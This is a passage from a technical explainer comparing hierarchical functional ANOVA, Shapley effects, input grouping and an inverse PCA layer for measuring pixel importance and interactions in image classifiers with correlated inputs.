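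The function g is a weighted sum of these building blocks, and the analyst finds the weights by solving 2^d linear equations. The solution is unique if every combination of inputs has a positive probability. But computing the building blocks involves dividing by a probability, so their values can be large in magnitude for rare combinations. For two binary pixels with a correlation of 0.95, the building block for the interaction equals 0.51 when the pixels agree and −20 when they differ.

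*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) extends the solution to inputs with any finite number of categories. Solving all the equations is practical for up to about 10,000 combinations of input values, or 13 binary pixels. For larger problems, the method adds building blocks one at a time, starting with those for single inputs, and stops at a chosen number.

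This made it possible to analyse a digit classifier using all 784 pixels of MNIST images, each converted to black or white. The output was the network's probability for the digit 3. Terms for single pixels took 10 seconds to compute and reproduced 54 per cent of the variance. With 10,000 building blocks, the calculation took 15 minutes and reproduced 86 per cent. To make this feasible, Ferrere and colleagues searched for interactions only among nearby pixels, so the result does not show whether distant pixels interact.

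The decomposition is also not unique here, because 60,000 images cover almost none of the 2^784 possible combinations. If two pixels are always equal, for example, the analyst can assign the credit to either one. Ferrere and colleagues point out that this problem comes from the data and affects any such decomposition. Their algorithm keeps whichever building blocks come first in its list, so part of the explanation depends on the list's order.

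For continuous inputs, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) replaces the product of signs with a product of polynomials and divides it by the joint density of the inputs in the set. It assumes that every input is bounded and that the joint density of all inputs stays between two positive constants. Photographs fit the density assumption poorly, because it requires noise images to have a density that isn't vanishingly small.

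They tested the method on six datasets with 8 to 81 inputs. Single inputs and pairs reproduced more than 80 per cent of the variance of every model they analysed. They did not study how quickly the estimates improve with more data, which they call the main limitation of their work.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has about 4.7 million pairs of pixel values. With three polynomials per input, the terms for single values and pairs would have about 42 million coefficients, but the dataset has only 50,000 training images. An analyst would have to discard almost all the pairs or make strong assumptions about the coefficients.

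The terms have become easier to calculate for models made of decision trees, because Bénard's 2025 TreeHFD algorithm estimates them from a sample of data. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) uses this algorithm but still calls computing the terms in general "a difficult and open problem".

### Shapley effects

Shapley effects apply the Shapley method to the variance of the output instead of a single prediction. Let c(u) = Var(E[g | xᵤ]) be the variance explained by knowing the inputs in u. The Shapley effect of input i is

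Shᵢ = (1/d) Σ (c(u and i) − c(u)) / C(d − 1, |u|),

where the sum runs over all sets u without i, and C(d − 1, |u|) is the number of such sets of the same size. This is the average increase in explained variance when the analyst learns xᵢ, taken over all possible orders of learning the inputs.

The effects cannot be negative because learning another input never reduces the explained variance. They sum to the output variance σ² because the explained variance rises from zero to σ² whatever order the inputs are learned in.

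In the test case, if the analyst learns x₁ first, it explains all of the variance and x₂ adds nothing. If the analyst learns x₂ first, it explains 0.90 of the variance and x₁ adds the remaining 0.10. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.55 for x₁ and 0.45 for x₂, so x₂ receives nearly half of the variance even though the network ignores it.

Il Idrissi and colleagues (2021) present this sharing as a solution to dependence. They consider it fair to divide equally the variance that correlated inputs explain in common. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque also recommend Shapley effects, because they combine dependence and interaction in one easily interpreted number per input. Both papers are aimed at engineering, where the inputs are often uncertain physical quantities. Measuring x₂ would remove 90 per cent of an engineer's uncertainty about the output, so a large attribution to x₂ makes sense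 for that purpose.

Janzing and colleagues objected that conditional Shapley values can credit an input that the program doesn't use, and the same objection applies here. Ferrere and colleagues take the same view in their test on continuous inputs, where they treat a value near zero as correct for an irrelevant input that depends on the others. The objection is convincing when the question is which pixels a classifier uses. If a network used one pixel but not its neighbours, a heatmap of Shapley effects would show a blurred patch around it.

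A variant by Ferrere and colleagues avoids this problem by starting from the hierarchical decomposition. It gives each input its own term plus an equal share of every interaction that includes it. In the test case, every term that contains x₂ is zero, so x₁ gets all the credit.

Shapley effects also cannot replace the mean dimension, because they always add up to the variance, whether or not the function has interactions. If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal inputs, each has a Shapley effect of half the variance for both x₁ + x₂ and x₁x₂, although only the product has an interaction.

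An exact calculation needs c(u) for all 2^d sets of inputs, a number with 925 digits for CIFAR-10. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque describe a cheaper method that samples m random orders and takes

N_v + m(d − 1)N_oN_i

runs of the model. Here N_v runs estimate the output variance. At each step, N_o is the number of times the analyst draws the known inputs, and N_i the number of times the remaining inputs are redrawn for each of these. With 1,000 orders, N_o = 1 and N_i = 3, CIFAR-10 would need about 9.2 million runs plus N_v, fewer than the 31 million in Hahn's code. The estimates might be noisy, but the number of runs would be manageable.

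The harder part is drawing realistic values for any set of missing pixels given the rest. A generative model that fills in missing parts of images could do this approximately, but its errors would affect the results. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque also use kriging, which builds a fast statistical approximation of a slow model from a limited number of runs. Kriging would not help here, because it replaces the model but still requires the conditional distributions of the inputs.

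### Grouping dependent inputs

If the dependent inputs form groups that are independent of one another, the analyst can treat each group as a single input. The ordinary functional ANOVA then holds exactly, with non-negative indices that sum to one. Chastaing and colleagues credit the idea to Sobol′ and its practical use to Jacques and others. Grouping requires no conditional distributions, because the analyst can swap a whole group between data points.

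The disadvantage is that the indices do not show which members of a group matter. In the test case, x₁ and x₂ form one group with an index of 1. Chastaing and colleagues' earlier paper addresses this by first dividing the variance among independent pairs, then applying the hierarchical decomposition within each pair.

In a small photograph, almost every pixel is correlated with many others, so the only independent group may be the whole image. Dividing a CIFAR-10 photograph into 16 square blocks would not make the blocks independent, because pixels on either side of a border would still be strongly correlated. Swapping a block would often create a visible edge around it. Grouping is more promising for large photographs, where distant areas may be nearly independent, but only if the analyst can deal with the pixels between them.

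### Comparison with the inverse PCA layer

The methods give these results for g = x₁:

| Method | x₁ (used) | x₂ (ignored) |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Total index, with conditional redraws | 0.10 | 0 |
| Hierarchical decomposition | 1.00 | 0 |
| Shapley effects | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Single-pixel swaps (τ′) | 1.00 | 0 |

Grouping assigns all the variance to the pair. The hierarchical decomposition identifies the pixel the network uses, whereas the inverse PCA layer gives x₁ and x₂ the same indices.

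The main advantage of the inverse PCA layer is that it can handle real images. Hahn and colleagues ran it on all 3,072 values in each CIFAR-10 photograph, whereas the largest image example for the hierarchical decomposition has 784 black-or-white pixels and leaves out most possible interactions. The layer needs only a covariance matrix, not conditional distributions or joint densities. Its indices are also never negative.

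The inverse PCA layer ignores any dependence that remains between components. In the earlier example of two components with a shared scale, swaps gave the wrong mean dimension for both z₁² + z₂² and z₁² − z₂². The hierarchical decomposition gives the correct value of 1 for both, because each function is the sum of a term in z₁ and a term in z₂.

An analyst could combine the two methods by applying the hierarchical decomposition to the first 20 principal components of CIFAR-10 instead of the pixels. With three polynomials per component, the terms for single components and pairs would have only 1,771 coefficients, which 50,000 images should be enough to estimate. The building blocks would require densities for at most two components at a time. The fit would miss interactions among three or more components and the effects of the other 3,052 components. But if swapping the same 20 components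 gave the fitted function a very different mean dimension than the decomposition did, the remaining dependence would be distorting the swap estimates.
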